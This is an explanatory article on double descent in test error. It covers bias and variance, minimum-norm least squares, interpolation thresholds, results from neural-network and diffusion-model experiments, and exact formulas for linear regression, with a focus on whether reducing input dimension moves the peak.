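# Double descent in test error, and whether reducing the dimension of the training inputs moves the peak

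## Test error, model capacity and what it means for a peak to move

Double descent is a pattern in which a model's error on new data first falls as the model grows, then rises to a peak around the size at which the model can only just reproduce its training data, and then falls again. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) named the pattern, although researchers had observed it in simple models since at least 1989. A similar curve can appear when the model's size is fixed and the training set grows, which *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) also treats as double descent.

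Most training inputs are long lists of numbers. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, for example, is a list of 784. Practitioners often shorten these lists before training. Whether this shifts the peak, removes it or does nothing to it depends on how they shorten the lists and what they plot.

### Error on new data

A model is trained on n examples. Each example pairs an input x, a list of d numbers called coordinates or features, with a label y, the number the model should predict. Theoretical work usually measures the error on an example as the squared difference between the prediction and the label. Training error is the average error on the n training examples. Test error, or risk, is the expected error on a new example from the same source.

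Suppose that labels follow y = f(x) + ε, where f is the true relationship and ε is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². Nothing in x helps to predict ε, so even a model that matched f perfectly would have a test error of σ². Excess risk is the test error minus σ². Some papers plot test error and others plot excess risk, but the peak is in the same place either way as long as σ² is constant along the horizontal axis.

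Test error below always refers to error at new inputs. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, points out that much of classical statistics instead measured error at the training inputs, with freshly drawn labels. On that measure, a second descent beyond the point of exact fit cannot happen. A model that fits every training label exactly predicts the old label at each training input. The fresh label differs from the old one by the difference between two independent noise draws, so the expected squared error is 2σ² regardless of the model's size.

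### Capacity and the interpolation threshold

Capacity is the range of functions that a model can represent. Belkin and colleagues equate it with the number of parameters P, the numbers adjusted during training. Suppose we have ten noisy measurements of a quantity that follows a gentle curve. A straight line has only two parameters and underfits because it cannot follow the curve. A polynomial of degree nine has ten coefficients, enough to pass through all ten points, but it can swing far above and below the true curve between them. When it does, it overfits, with zero training error but a large error on new data.

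Interpolation means fitting the training data exactly, and the interpolation threshold is the model size or sample count at which a model can only just do this. In the polynomial example, the threshold is ten coefficients for ten points. A classifier with K classes usually has K outputs, so each example supplies K numbers to fit and the rule of thumb becomes P ≈ nK. Models below the threshold are underparameterised, while those above it are overparameterised and can fit the data in many ways.

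The number of parameters in a neural network does not determine whether it fits its training data, because a large network may still have a high training error if training stops early. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, therefore define the threshold by what the training procedure achieves. The procedure's effective model complexity is the largest number of samples on which it reaches, on average, a training error close to zero. The threshold is the point where that number equals n, the number of training samples. Longer training can raise the effective complexity without adding parameters. They use 0.1 as the cutoff for "close to zero" but concede that they have no principled way to choose it.

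Researchers disagree about whether P is the right measure of capacity. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) argues for a count of effective parameters instead, which measures how flexibly a trained model uses its data. A later section covers this argument.

### Bias, variance and the U-shaped curve

Imagine drawing many training sets from the same source, training the same kind of model on each, and recording every model's prediction at one input x. The predictions have an average and a spread. Bias is the gap between the average and the true value f(x). Variance is the mean squared distance of the predictions from their own average. For squared error the two combine exactly, in an identity that Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, states in this form:

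expected squared error at x = (average prediction − f(x))² + variance of the prediction + σ²

If the true value is 10, the predictions average 9 with a variance of 4, and the noise variance is 1, then the expected squared error is 1 (squared bias) + 4 (variance) + 1 (noise) = 6, of which 5 is excess.

This identity is the bias-variance decomposition, which Curth warns against confusing with the bias-variance tradeoff. The decomposition holds for any model, while the tradeoff is the further claim that bias falls and variance rises as capacity grows. If so, their sum traces a U, high on the left from underfitting and high on the right from overfitting, with the best model at the bottom. Van Erven (2026) still teaches this U in *Machine Learning Theory 2026 Lecture 7*, building it from approximation error, the shortfall of the best model in the class, and estimation error, the further loss from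 having to choose a model with limited data.

Double descent is consistent with the bias-variance decomposition but conflicts with the claim that variance keeps rising as capacity grows. In Zhao's account, variance can climb steeply up to the interpolation threshold and fall beyond it. The next section describes the proposed reconciliation.

### Least squares and its weak directions

One can calculate all of this for linear regression. The prediction is a weighted sum of the coordinates, w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, so the model has one parameter per coordinate. The training inputs form a table X with n rows and d columns. Least squares chooses the weights that minimize the sum of squared training errors.

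With more samples than coordinates, and no redundant coordinates, one set of weights is best. With more coordinates than samples, many sets typically fit perfectly, so the method needs a tie-break. For example, if the only training example has input (1, 2) and label 5, the weights (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all fit it exactly. Their sums of squares are 25, 10 and 5, and no exact fit has a sum smaller than 5. So (1, 2) is the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squares among all weights that fit equally well. A practical reason for this tie-break is that gradient descent, the standard method of training by small downhill steps, ends at the minimum-norm solution if it starts from zero weights (Nakkiran, 2019, *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*).

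If each input has two coordinates, the training inputs can be plotted as points on a table top, and a fitted linear model is a flat sheet above the table whose height at each spot is the prediction. Suppose the points form a long, narrow cloud. Along its length they are spread far apart, so they fix the slope of the sheet well. Across its width they lie close together, so a small error in one label can tilt the sheet steeply and make the predictions badly wrong for new inputs off to the side.

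X has a singular value for each of its principal directions, which measures how strongly the training inputs vary in that direction. Least squares divides by the singular value when it computes the weight along that direction. If the label noise has a component of size 1 for that direction, the error in the weight is 0.1 when the singular value is 10, and 10 when it is 0.1. A singular value of exactly zero does less harm, because the training inputs don't vary in that direction and the minimum-norm solution puts no weight there. The interpolation peak in linear regression comes from directions in which the training inputs vary only a little, as a later section shows.

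Ridge regularisation is the classical remedy. It adds a constant λ times the sum of squared weights to the training error. When estimating the weight along a direction with singular value s, ridge multiplies the noise by s/(s² + λ), whereas least squares multiplies it by 1/s. With s = 0.1 and λ = 1, the factor drops from 10 to about 0.1. Ridge also introduces bias, because it keeps only the fraction s²/(s² + λ) of the true weight, here about 1 per cent. Where s = 10 it keeps 99 per cent, so almost all the shrinkage is along directions with small singular values. As λ shrinks to zero, the ridge solution approaches the minimum-norm one, hence "ridgeless" in the title of Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*.

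### Covariance, rank and principal components

The singular values of X describe one training set, whereas the covariance matrix Σ describes the distribution the inputs are drawn from. Σ is a d by d table that records how much each coordinate varies and how each pair varies together. It also has principal directions, with a variance along each. If the inputs have mean zero, the squared singular values of X, divided by n, are close to these variances when there are many samples, but can differ greatly from them when there are few.

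The rank r is the number of independent directions in which the inputs vary at all. If one coordinate records a length in metres and another the same length in feet, then d is 2 and r is 1. A pixel that is black in every image adds one to d and nothing to r. Deleting the duplicate length or the black pixel removes no variation, so it lowers d without changing r. The rank of the training table X is at most the smaller of r and n.

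Rank counts every direction in which the inputs vary, however slightly, while effective rank gives less weight to directions with little variance. The version relevant here is the total variance of the inputs divided by the variance along the direction of greatest variance. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) uses it along with several refinements. If one direction has variance 100 and ninety-nine others have variance 1, the rank is 100 and the effective rank is 199/100, or about 2. If all the nonzero variances are equal, the effective rank equals the rank.

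Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction of greatest variance, then the direction of greatest variance at right angles to it, and so on. It replaces each input with its coordinates along the first k directions. For example, *Probabilistic calibration of crystal plasticity material models* (2026), a materials science paper, reduces 13 average stress values for each of 900 training samples to four components, which together hold 99.9 per cent of the variance. Principal component regression (PCR) is least squares on the first k components.

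### What goes on the horizontal axis

A peak has a position only relative to an axis, which can be the number of samples n, the number of input coordinates d (or k after a reduction), the number of parameters P or, for a neural network, the width H, the number of units in a hidden layer. In plain linear regression, the parameter count equals the input dimension, as d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli (2020) stress in *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting*, so reducing the input dimension also shrinks the model. In a neural network, extra width can restore the parameters lost by reducing the input dimension.

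A fully connected network with d inputs, one hidden layer of H units and K output classes has P = (d + 1)H + (H + 1)K parameters. Suppose, for illustration, that its test error peaks exactly where P = nK, where n is the number of training examples and K = 10, and that the images are shrunk from 28 by 28 pixels to 14 by 14, so that d drops from 784 to 196.

| Horizontal axis | Peak at d = 784 | Peak at d = 196 |
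|---|---|---|
| Parameters P, with n = 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Width H, with n = 1,000 | about 13 | about 48 |
| Samples n, with H = 100 | about 7,950 | about 2,070 |

The same change to the data leaves the peak in place on the first axis, moves it right on the second and moves it left on the third. Two experimenters could therefore report opposite findings from the same networks and both be correct. If the axis is d itself, shrinking the images instead moves the experiment along the curve, towards the peak or away from it.

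### Four outcomes

Once the axis is settled, reducing the dimension of the inputs can do four things to a peak in test error. It can move the peak to a different value on that axis, remove it, replace it with two or more separate peaks, or leave it in place. A peak that stays in place may become lower or higher, but a change in height alone does not move it.

These categories can be hard to tell apart in real plots. A peak that has moved beyond the largest model in the experiment looks the same as one that has vanished, and a very low peak can be hidden by the variation between training runs. A peak also may not sit at the interpolation threshold, so whether the threshold moved has to be judged from training error, and whether the peak moved has to be judged separately from test error.

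### Fixed and fitted reductions

Two reductions to the same number of dimensions can affect the peak differently if one is fixed and the other is fitted. A fixed reduction is a map chosen without looking at the training inputs, such as averaging each two-by-two block of pixels in an image. A fitted reduction is computed from the training inputs, usually by PCA, so another sample from the same source would give somewhat different directions. In both cases the experimenter also applies the map to the test inputs.

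Huang, Hogg and Villar (2020), in *Dimensionality reduction, regularization, and generalization in overparameterized regressions*, make the same distinction between projections built from the training data and projections chosen independently of it. The distinction matters because of the weak directions described above. PCA on the training set keeps the k directions with the largest singular values in that set and discards the rest. A fixed map does not select directions this way, and the projected training data may itself have small singular values.

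PCA can be either kind of reduction, depending on where the components come from. Some theoretical work takes them from the true covariance Σ, which is unknown in practice but makes the mathematics easier. Huang and colleagues call least squares on those components "oracle" PCR. It resembles ordinary PCR, but it is a fixed reduction because it does not use the training inputs to choose the directions.

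## Double descent in neural networks and the proposed reconciliation with the bias-variance tradeoff

Textbooks taught that a model with zero training error has overfitted and will usually predict new data badly. By the late 2010s, practitioners routinely trained neural networks to zero training error, and the networks still predicted new data well. Belkin and colleagues proposed that the textbooks and the practitioners were describing different parts of a single curve of test error against model capacity.

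### A small network on handwritten digits

Their main neural-network experiment used n = 4,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so d = 784, and there are K = 10 digit classes. They trained fully connected networks with one hidden layer, changing only the width H. Each network has nK = 40,000 numbers to fit and 795H + 10 parameters, so the two counts match at about 50 hidden units. As the width increased, test error fell, rose to a peak near that point, and then fell again.

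Belkin and colleagues started networks above the threshold from random weights, but started each network below it from the trained weights of a smaller one, because small networks often get stuck during gradient descent. This change in starting weights could itself produce a kink at the threshold, so it is useful that they also ran the MNIST experiment with random starting weights throughout. The results varied far more, and training error no longer fell steadily with network size, but the peak and the second descent were still visible.

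They also trained on cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They converted the photographs to greyscale and shrank them to 8 by 8 pixels, which cuts d from 1,024 to 64. This reduction is fixed, and the interpolation threshold was again at nK parameters. The results show that a peak can still occur after this reduction, but not whether it moved, because they did not train the same networks on the full-size photographs.

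### Random features and trees

Random-feature models give cleaner evidence because one can compute their best fit exactly. They are two-layer networks whose first-layer weights stay at their random starting values. Training adjusts only the output weights, so it amounts to minimum-norm linear regression on H computed features.

When these models were trained on n = 10,000 MNIST images, their test error peaked at H = 10,000 features, where they were useless as classifiers. With more features, the error fell below the lowest value reached before the peak. The kernel machine, which the models approach as H goes to infinity, had the lowest error.

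Belkin and colleagues repeated this on photographs, house numbers, speech and newsgroup posts, again with 10,000 examples each. The input dimension d ranged from 100 for the newsgroup posts to 1,024 for the images, and the threshold was at 10,000 features every time. This is not a controlled comparison, because the data sets differ in much besides d. But the result is expected, because the number of trainable weights in a random-feature model does not depend on d.

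The evidence from decision trees is weaker. A decision tree sorts examples into groups called leaves and predicts one value per leaf, so a tree with n leaves can fit n examples. To go past that point, Belkin and colleagues averaged several fully grown trees and measured model size by the number of trees instead of leaves. Test error peaked near the switch from counting leaves to counting trees, and a later section discusses the objection that the switch itself creates the peak.

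### Why a larger model might predict better

In the proposed explanation, a model at the threshold can only just fit the training data exactly, so it has to put large weights on features that are only weakly present in the training examples. Beyond the threshold, each extra feature adds functions that fit the data exactly, so the smallest norm among them tends to fall. A smaller norm goes with a smoother function, which should predict better if the true relationship is smooth.

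In the random-feature experiments, the norm of the weights peaked when the number of features H equaled the number of training points n, then fell as H grew. Belkin and colleagues also fitted ten points with one-dimensional inputs, using 40 random features and then 4,000. Both curves passed through every point, but the curve with 4,000 features was visibly smoother, and its weight norm was about 159, compared with about 695 for the curve with 40.

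They also proved a bound for the noiseless case. Suppose the inputs are uniform over a d-dimensional cube, the true function h* belongs to the kernel machine's class, and h is any function in that class that fits the data exactly. Then, with high probability, the largest gap between h and h* anywhere in the cube is less than

A · exp(−B (n / log n)^(1/d)) · (‖h*‖ + ‖h‖)

where A and B are constants and ‖·‖ is the norm. A smaller ‖h‖ gives a smaller bound, which is the support the explanation needs.

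The theorem's bound depends strongly on the input dimension d. With n = 4,000, the term (n / log n)^(1/d) is about 22 for d = 2 but about 1.008 for d = 784, and a thousand times more data would raise the d = 784 value only to about 1.016. For inputs that fill the 784-dimensional cube, the theorem therefore guarantees almost no improvement from extra data. Digit images occupy only a small part of the cube, so the bound may be too pessimistic for them. The theorem also leaves out label noise, which affects the height of the peak.

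The weakest step is probably the inference from small norm to good predictions, because it depends on how one measures size. In a blog post, Nakkiran and colleagues fitted a polynomial of degree 1,000 to noisy samples from a cubic, using gradient descent. The fitted curve passed through all the points and still tracked the cubic closely. A reader replied that this depended on the scaling of the basis polynomials, and that the high-degree fit badly overfitted when each one was rescaled to the same size. Nakkiran and colleagues tried the rescaling and agreed that the fit looked quite different. It was now a fairly smooth curve with narrow spikes, though its test error was still much lower than that of a degree-20 polynomial. In this example, the second descent still occurred with a poor choice of norm, but there was less support for the claim that large models find the sensible answer.

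### What the reconciliation keeps and what it changes

Below the threshold, test error follows the classical U-shaped curve, and its rise towards the peak is ordinary overfitting. Belkin and colleagues thought many large networks of the time were in this range. By the nK rule, a network would need around a billion parameters to interpolate ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in a thousand classes, and many ImageNet networks had fewer.

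Belkin and colleagues drop the assumption that test error keeps rising along the right arm of the U, along with the advice never to fit the training data exactly. They also distinguish how many functions a model can represent from how simple the function selected by training is, which the classical picture did not. Past the interpolation threshold, the number of functions the model can represent keeps growing, while the function that training selects can become simpler.

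Zhao stresses that larger models do not always predict better. In linear regression, whether the error falls beyond the peak depends on how strong the signal is relative to the noise. For ordinary neural networks, the smallest-norm explanation was a conjecture in 2019, because nobody had shown that gradient descent on all the weights picks smallest-norm solutions in general. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar reject the reconciliation because they object to counting parameters. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) points out that earlier double-descent studies had examined only test error, which can fall while variance is still rising, so they did not test the bias-variance account directly.

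### Earlier observations

Belkin and colleagues suggested that statisticians might have missed double descent because classical work used small, fixed sets of features, richer models were nearly always regularised, and the peak in neural networks is narrow enough to fall between the model sizes people try.

Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, replied that earlier researchers had already seen the phenomenon. In 1989 Vallet and colleagues trained classifiers by minimum-norm linear regression on artificial data and observed double descent as the sample size grew. In 1990 Opper and colleagues gave a first theoretical result, proving that in particular settings with very many parameters, the minimum-norm solution improves as soon as the ratio of samples to parameters moves away from 1 in either direction. In 2000 Duin plotted test error against the number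 of features on real data and got curves much like those published in 2019.

In 1998 Skurichina and Duin did the opposite of dimension reduction: they improved a classifier at the peak, with as many features as samples, by adding random features. If a model is exactly at the peak, either adding or removing features may therefore help, and an improvement after dropping features doesn't show that the dropped features were harmful.

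Loog and colleagues add that some methods may have no peak. In the old results, the linear support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points, improved steadily. They credit the 2019 work with going well beyond linear methods, to two-layer networks and random forests.

### Width, training time and sample count

Nakkiran and colleagues then looked for double descent in networks people used in practice. They trained ResNet18s and five-layer convolutional networks to classify images, and transformers to translate text. They varied the width of the layers and trained for a long time, up to 4,000 passes through the data for the ResNets. With 15 per cent of the training labels wrong, the test error of ResNets on CIFAR-10 peaked when the networks were just wide enough to fit the training set.

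A similar peak appeared over training time. Test error kept falling for very small networks. For medium-sized networks, which could only barely fit the data by the end, it fell and then rose, so stopping early was best. For large networks it fell, rose, and fell again, and in some runs the final error was below the first minimum.

Nakkiran and colleagues found that training on more data can increase test loss. They trained transformers to translate German into English on 4,000 sentences and on 18,000, with no added label noise. More data lowers the curve of test loss against model size overall, but it also shifts the peak to the right, because fitting more sentences takes a larger model. At some intermediate sizes the shift outweighed the overall drop, and the model trained on 18,000 sentences had higher test loss. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the two effects roughly cancelled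 over a range of sizes, so four times as much data made no difference.

Nakkiran and colleagues try to unify these effects with a single quantity, effective model complexity, which is the largest number of samples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly. They hypothesize that when this quantity is well below or well above the number of training samples n, any change that raises it lowers test error. When it is close to n, raising it may lower or raise test error. Older measures of capacity, such as the VC dimension, depend on neither the labels nor the training procedure. Both affect where the peak occurs, so Nakkiran and colleagues argue that these measures cannot locate it.

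The hypothesis fits the experiments but is imprecise. Nakkiran and colleagues do not define "well below" and "well above", and they concede that they do not fully understand what sets the width of the region between them. Because the hypothesis allows test error to rise or fall in that region, a missing peak is hard to count against it. They did not vary input dimension, but the hypothesis still usefully predicts that reducing it should move the peak only to the extent that this changes how many samples the trained model can fit.

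The peak is also easy to avoid in practice. Nakkiran and colleagues report that it often disappears when training stops at the best moment, although it remained for ResNets on CIFAR-100, a version of the photograph collection with 100 classes. They found no case in which more data increased test error under optimal stopping. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) gives early stopping and the usual training method as a possible reason why double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size.

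### Label noise and the height of the peak

For these experiments, Nakkiran and colleagues replaced a fixed share of the training labels with random wrong ones once before training. On CIFAR-10 with clean labels, ResNet test error only flattened out near the threshold. As they added label noise, the plateau became a peak and moved towards larger models, since memorising wrong labels takes more capacity. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) also reports that label noise strengthens the peak and moves it towards larger models, and concludes that a peak at the threshold is not universal in deep learning.

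Added label noise is not strictly necessary for a peak, since the CIFAR-100 and translation experiments produced peaks without it. Nakkiran and colleagues think the cause is a mismatch between the model family and the true relationship between inputs and labels, and that label noise is a convenient way to create that mismatch. They support this with a thought experiment in which the labels are scrambled by a fixed rule too intricate for the networks to learn. A perfect predictor would lose nothing, because the rule is deterministic, but for the networks the scrambled labels would act like noise and should produce the same peak.

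Averaging many networks gives some evidence about how noise affects networks at the threshold. In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) call the earlier explanations intuitive but descriptive and hard to test. They trained five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with every training label drawn at random, so the best possible prediction gives each class a probability of one tenth, for a loss of log 10, or about 2.303. Near the peak, ordinary networks had an average loss of 8.659 because they made confident wrong predictions.

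Cheng and Spiegel then used a noisy form of gradient descent to sample many plausible networks, and averaged their predicted probabilities. The loss was 2.303. With 20 per cent label noise, the averaged predictor also showed no pronounced peak.

This fits the view that the peak is mostly variance. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging, because the sampling method also penalizes large weights, which can shrink a peak on its own. In a second test they averaged ordinary networks. With 20 per cent noise, the rise in classification error between two widths near the peak disappeared once the average included 32 or more networks. With fully random labels, a rise in loss remained with 16 networks, the most they averaged in that setting.

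### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate images, are a harder test for the reconciliation. During training, the network learns to predict random noise that has been added to an image. It then generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing the predicted noise step by step. In practice, large diffusion models that train for too long start to reproduce their training images, although one might expect the familiar test-error curve because each training step is a regression with squared error.

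Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, explain the location of the peak by comparing how many trainable weights the network has with how many numbers it has to fit. They pair each of n images with m fixed noise patterns, which gives nm training pairs. The target for each pair is a list of d numbers, one per pixel, so the network has to fit nmd numbers. A random-feature model with H features has Hd trainable weights, because each of the d outputs needs its own H weights. The two counts are equal when Hd = nmd, or H = nm, and the theory puts the peak exactly there.

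Urfin and colleagues checked this with U-Nets, the convolutional networks common in image generation, with about 29,000 to 240 million parameters. They trained them on greyscale face photographs from the CelebA collection at 32 by 32 pixels. The peak moved to larger networks as either the number of images n or the number of noise patterns per image m grew. It sat near P = nmd, where P is the number of parameters and d is the number of pixels per image. For 2,048 images with eight noise patterns each, that is about 17 million parameters. They do not expect the match to hold in general, because the nmd targets are strongly correlated and convolutional networks reuse their weights across the image.

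Ordinary training draws fresh noise each time an image is used, so m is roughly the number of passes through the data, often around 2,000. By the same rule, the peak for those 2,048 small images would be at about 4 billion parameters, far more than anyone would give a network trained on them. As m grows without limit, the peak disappears. This would explain why Marion and Wu, who drew fresh noise at every step, found no peak when they varied model size.

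However, the point where test error starts to rise does not shift with m. In the random-feature theory, the rise starts when H reaches about n, so practical models are in the long rise before the peak and never reach it. Beyond the peak, test error falls only to a plateau above its first minimum.

Urfin and colleagues measured bias and variance separately and found that variance rises and falls as in the standard account. Bias, however, starts to grow before the peak and does not fall again, because a model that fits many noisy copies of each training image learns to steer noise back towards those particular images. Training still favours simple solutions, but this leads the model towards memorisation. The result limits the argument of Belkin and colleagues, who assumed that the smoothest exact fit is close to the truth.

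With regularisation, either a well-chosen ridge penalty in the theory or early stopping in the U-Nets, test error fell steadily as the models grew and the peak disappeared. The early-stopped U-Nets still showed double descent in a separate score for the realism of the generated images. Urfin and colleagues suspect this happened because they stopped training at the best test error instead of the best score. They tested only one image dataset, on networks much smaller than current ones.

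Input dimension affects the peak differently in a diffusion model than in a classifier, because a diffusion model's output is as long as its input. In the random-feature theory, halving the number of pixels, d, leaves the peak at the same width, H = nm, but halves the number of parameters at which it occurs. In a one-hidden-layer classifier, the peak instead stays at the same number of parameters. Urfin and colleagues kept their U-Net images at one size, so the evidence for the dependence on d is the theory and the approximate match at d = 1,024. The theory also predicts a second peak at nm = d, where the number of noisy training images equals the number of pixels. If test error is plotted against the number of images, the position of this peak is proportional to d.

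## Linear regression with equally varying inputs: why the peak sits where samples equal dimensions

Test error in ordinary linear regression also peaks where the number of samples equals the number of input dimensions, and there one can calculate the peak exactly. The simplest case has isotropic inputs, which vary equally in every direction. Suppose that the d coordinates of each input are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is a weighted sum of the coordinates plus normal noise of variance σ². β is the list of true weights, and ‖β‖² is the sum of their squares. Both the rank and the effective rank of these inputs are d.

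The model is fit by least squares, using the minimum-norm solution when many sets of weights fit equally well. The excess risk of the trained weights ŵ is ‖ŵ − β‖², the sum of their squared differences from the true weights β. This holds because the coordinates of a new input are independent and each has variance 1.

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2020), in *Two Models of Double Descent for Weak Features*, proved a formula for the test error at every finite n and d. Subtracting σ² gives the expected excess risk:

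- more samples than dimensions (n > d + 1): σ² · d/(n − d − 1)
- fewer samples than dimensions (n < d − 1): ‖β‖² · (1 − n/d) + σ² · n/(d − n − 1)

When n is d − 1, d or d + 1, the expected excess risk is infinite. Hastie and colleagues derived the same curve in the limit where n and d grow in proportion. Their derivation requires only that the input coordinates be independent, with equal variance and without too many extreme values, so the inputs need not be normal.

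The table splits the excess risk for d = 200, ‖β‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.25 into missed signal (the ‖β‖² term) and amplified noise (the σ² term). For comparison, a model that always predicts zero has an excess risk of ‖β‖² = 1.

| Samples n | Missed signal | Amplified noise | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 190 | 0.05 | 5.28 | 5.33 |
| 210 | 0 | 5.56 | 5.56 |
| 400 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

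### Where the terms come from

With more samples than dimensions, least squares has one best set of weights, which equals β plus an error caused entirely by the noise. Each column of the training table X holds the n values of one coordinate. Least squares estimates that coordinate's weight using only the part of the column that no combination of the other d − 1 columns can reproduce. If that part has squared length L, the error in the weight has variance σ²/L.

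The other columns take up d − 1 of the n directions in which a column can point, so L is a sum of n − d + 1 squared normal draws and has average n − d + 1. The average of 1/L is 1/(n − d − 1), which is larger than 1/(n − d + 1) because an occasional tiny L has a huge reciprocal. Adding up the average of σ²/L over all d weights gives the formula.

With 400 samples, L averages 201, and the error in each estimated weight has a variance of about 0.001. With 210 samples, L averages only 11, and the variance is about 0.028. That is more than five times the average square of the true weights, which is 1/200, or 0.005. With 201 samples, L is the sum of two squared draws, and with 200 it is a single squared draw. In both cases the average of 1/L is infinite.

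The average error can be infinite even though each training set gives a finite error, because rare training sets with very large errors dominate the average. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) therefore reports medians instead of means, over 128 simulated repetitions with d = 128 and up to 512 samples.

With fewer samples than dimensions, the training inputs span only an n-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space. The minimum-norm solution has no component outside that subspace, so it misses the part of β that lies there. Because the inputs vary equally in every direction, the subspace captures a share n/d of ‖β‖² on average. With d = 200, the solution therefore misses on average half of the signal at 100 samples and 5 per cent at 190.

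The noise term has the same explanation as before, with rows in place of columns. The fit has to match every training label exactly, including its noise. To match the noise in one label without changing the fit to the others, the weights can use only the part of that input perpendicular to the other n − 1 inputs. The squared length of this part is a sum of d − n + 1 squared normal draws, and when the part is short, the weights have to be large. Summing the expected noise error over the n samples gives σ² · n/(d − n − 1). The missed signal lies outside the directions that the inputs span and the noise error lies inside them, so the two squared errors add.

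Papers differ on how much of the missed signal to call bias. Hastie and colleagues treat the training inputs as fixed, so all of it is bias. Nakkiran redraws the inputs along with the labels, which matches the definition in the opening section, and then the bias is only (1 − n/d)²‖β‖². With 100 samples that is 0.25 instead of 0.50, and the other 0.25 counts as variance because it depends on which directions the inputs happen to span. Under both definitions, bias falls as the number of samples grows, and the peak consists of variance.

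### Why small singular values appear at n = d

The amplified noise also equals σ² times the sum of 1/s² over the nonzero singular values s of X. The peak therefore occurs where some singular values are small but not zero.

The smallest nonzero singular value of a large table of independent normal draws is roughly the gap between √n and √d. With d = 200, that is about 4 at n = 100, about 0.4 at n = 190 and about 6 at n = 400. At n = 200 it is usually below 0.1, so one direction alone can add more than 0.25/0.01 = 25 to the excess risk. In *Double descent in the condition number* (2019), Poggio, Kur and Banburski plotted the condition number, which is the largest singular value divided by the smallest. For a normal random table, it is largest at n = d.

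Nakkiran explains why the weak direction appears when the number of samples equals the number of dimensions. Suppose there are already 199 inputs and a 200th arrives. Its squared length is about 200, but on average 199 of that lies in directions the earlier inputs already span, and only 1 lies in the one missing direction. The new sample adds a dimension to the fit, but the only data about that dimension is a component of size about 1. In a simplified version, Nakkiran lets the earlier inputs point along separate axes with length d, so every nonzero singular value is 200. One ordinary new input then cuts the smallest to about 1 or less. The problem is worse with real inputs, because the earlier ones overlap and have already left weak directions.

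This problem is mild when n is far below d. Two random inputs in 200 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so each adds a direction with plenty of variation. When n is far above d, many samples have a small component along each direction, and together these components give a precise estimate of its weight.

All directions have the same variance here, so they all become well determined at about the same number of samples. *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (2026) attributes the single peak to this uniformity. Inputs of unequal variance or lower rank behave differently, as later sections show.

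### More data can hurt

In the example, going from 100 samples to 190 raises the excess risk from 0.75 to 5.33, so someone with 190 samples would do better to fit the model on only 100 of them. This is sample-wise double descent, where the horizontal axis is the number of samples. The excess risk doesn't fall back below its value at 100 samples until there are 268. From 150 to 250 samples, the fitted model is worse than always predicting zero.

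These numbers depend on the signal-to-noise ratio ‖β‖²/σ², which is 4 here. Hastie and colleagues show that the minimum-norm fit beats the zero prediction on the n < d side only if the ratio is above 1. If it is 1 or less, the excess risk starts at that of the zero prediction and rises with every added sample until the peak. At higher ratios, the range of n where adding samples raises the risk is narrower. Nakkiran simulated d = 1,000 with a ratio of 100, averaging 50 trials, and the results closely matched the formula. In that case the excess risk falls until about n = 900, where it is about 0.19, then rises towards the peak at n = 1,000.

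One can also hold n at 200 and vary d, keeping ‖β‖² at 1 so that the same amount of signal is spread over more coordinates as d grows. The excess risk is 0.25 at d = 100, 5.28 at d = 190, 5.60 at d = 210 and 0.75 at d = 400. After that it rises towards 1, because the 200 samples span an ever smaller share of the directions. The risk therefore peaks at d = n and then falls again, but it stays well above its value at d = 100. Hastie and colleagues find that in this setting the lowest risk always lies at d < n.

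Larger models can have lower test error when the added features carry additional signal. Belkin, Hsu and Xu consider labels that depend on 100 features, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 25, and train models on 40 samples using a random subset of p features. Test error is 1.04 with no features, peaks around p = 40, and is lowest with all 100, at about 0.67. If the features are added in order of importance instead, the best model has fewer features than samples, as the classical account would suggest. The improvement past the peak therefore depends on the order in which features are added.

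### Three conditions for the peak

The formulas above average over all training sets and all test inputs. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Double Descent Demystified*, look at a single prediction instead. They write each training label as the prediction of the best possible linear model plus a residual error. The error of the fitted model on a new input, compared with that best linear model, then contains a sum over the principal directions of X, in which each direction contributes a product of three numbers:

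(1/s) × (extent of the new input along the direction) × (component of the training residuals for the direction)

If n is smaller than d, the model also misses the part of the signal outside the span of the training inputs, but the error this adds is bounded. The error blows up only if the training inputs have a small nonzero singular value in some direction, the test input has a large component along that direction, and the residual errors affect the fit along it.

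The peak appears only when the test inputs extend along the weak directions. The training inputs barely do, so the factor 1/s cancels and the error measured at them has no peak. *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning* (2025) gives the excess risk at the training inputs as σ²d/n when n > d. In the example with 210 samples, this is 0.24, compared with 5.56 at new inputs.

The peak requires residual errors. With σ² = 0, only the missed signal remains in the formulas, and the excess risk is 0.50 at n = 100, 0.05 at n = 190 and zero from n = 200 on, with no peak. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* confirms this in simulations, where a peak appears with a noise standard deviation of 0.3 but not without noise.

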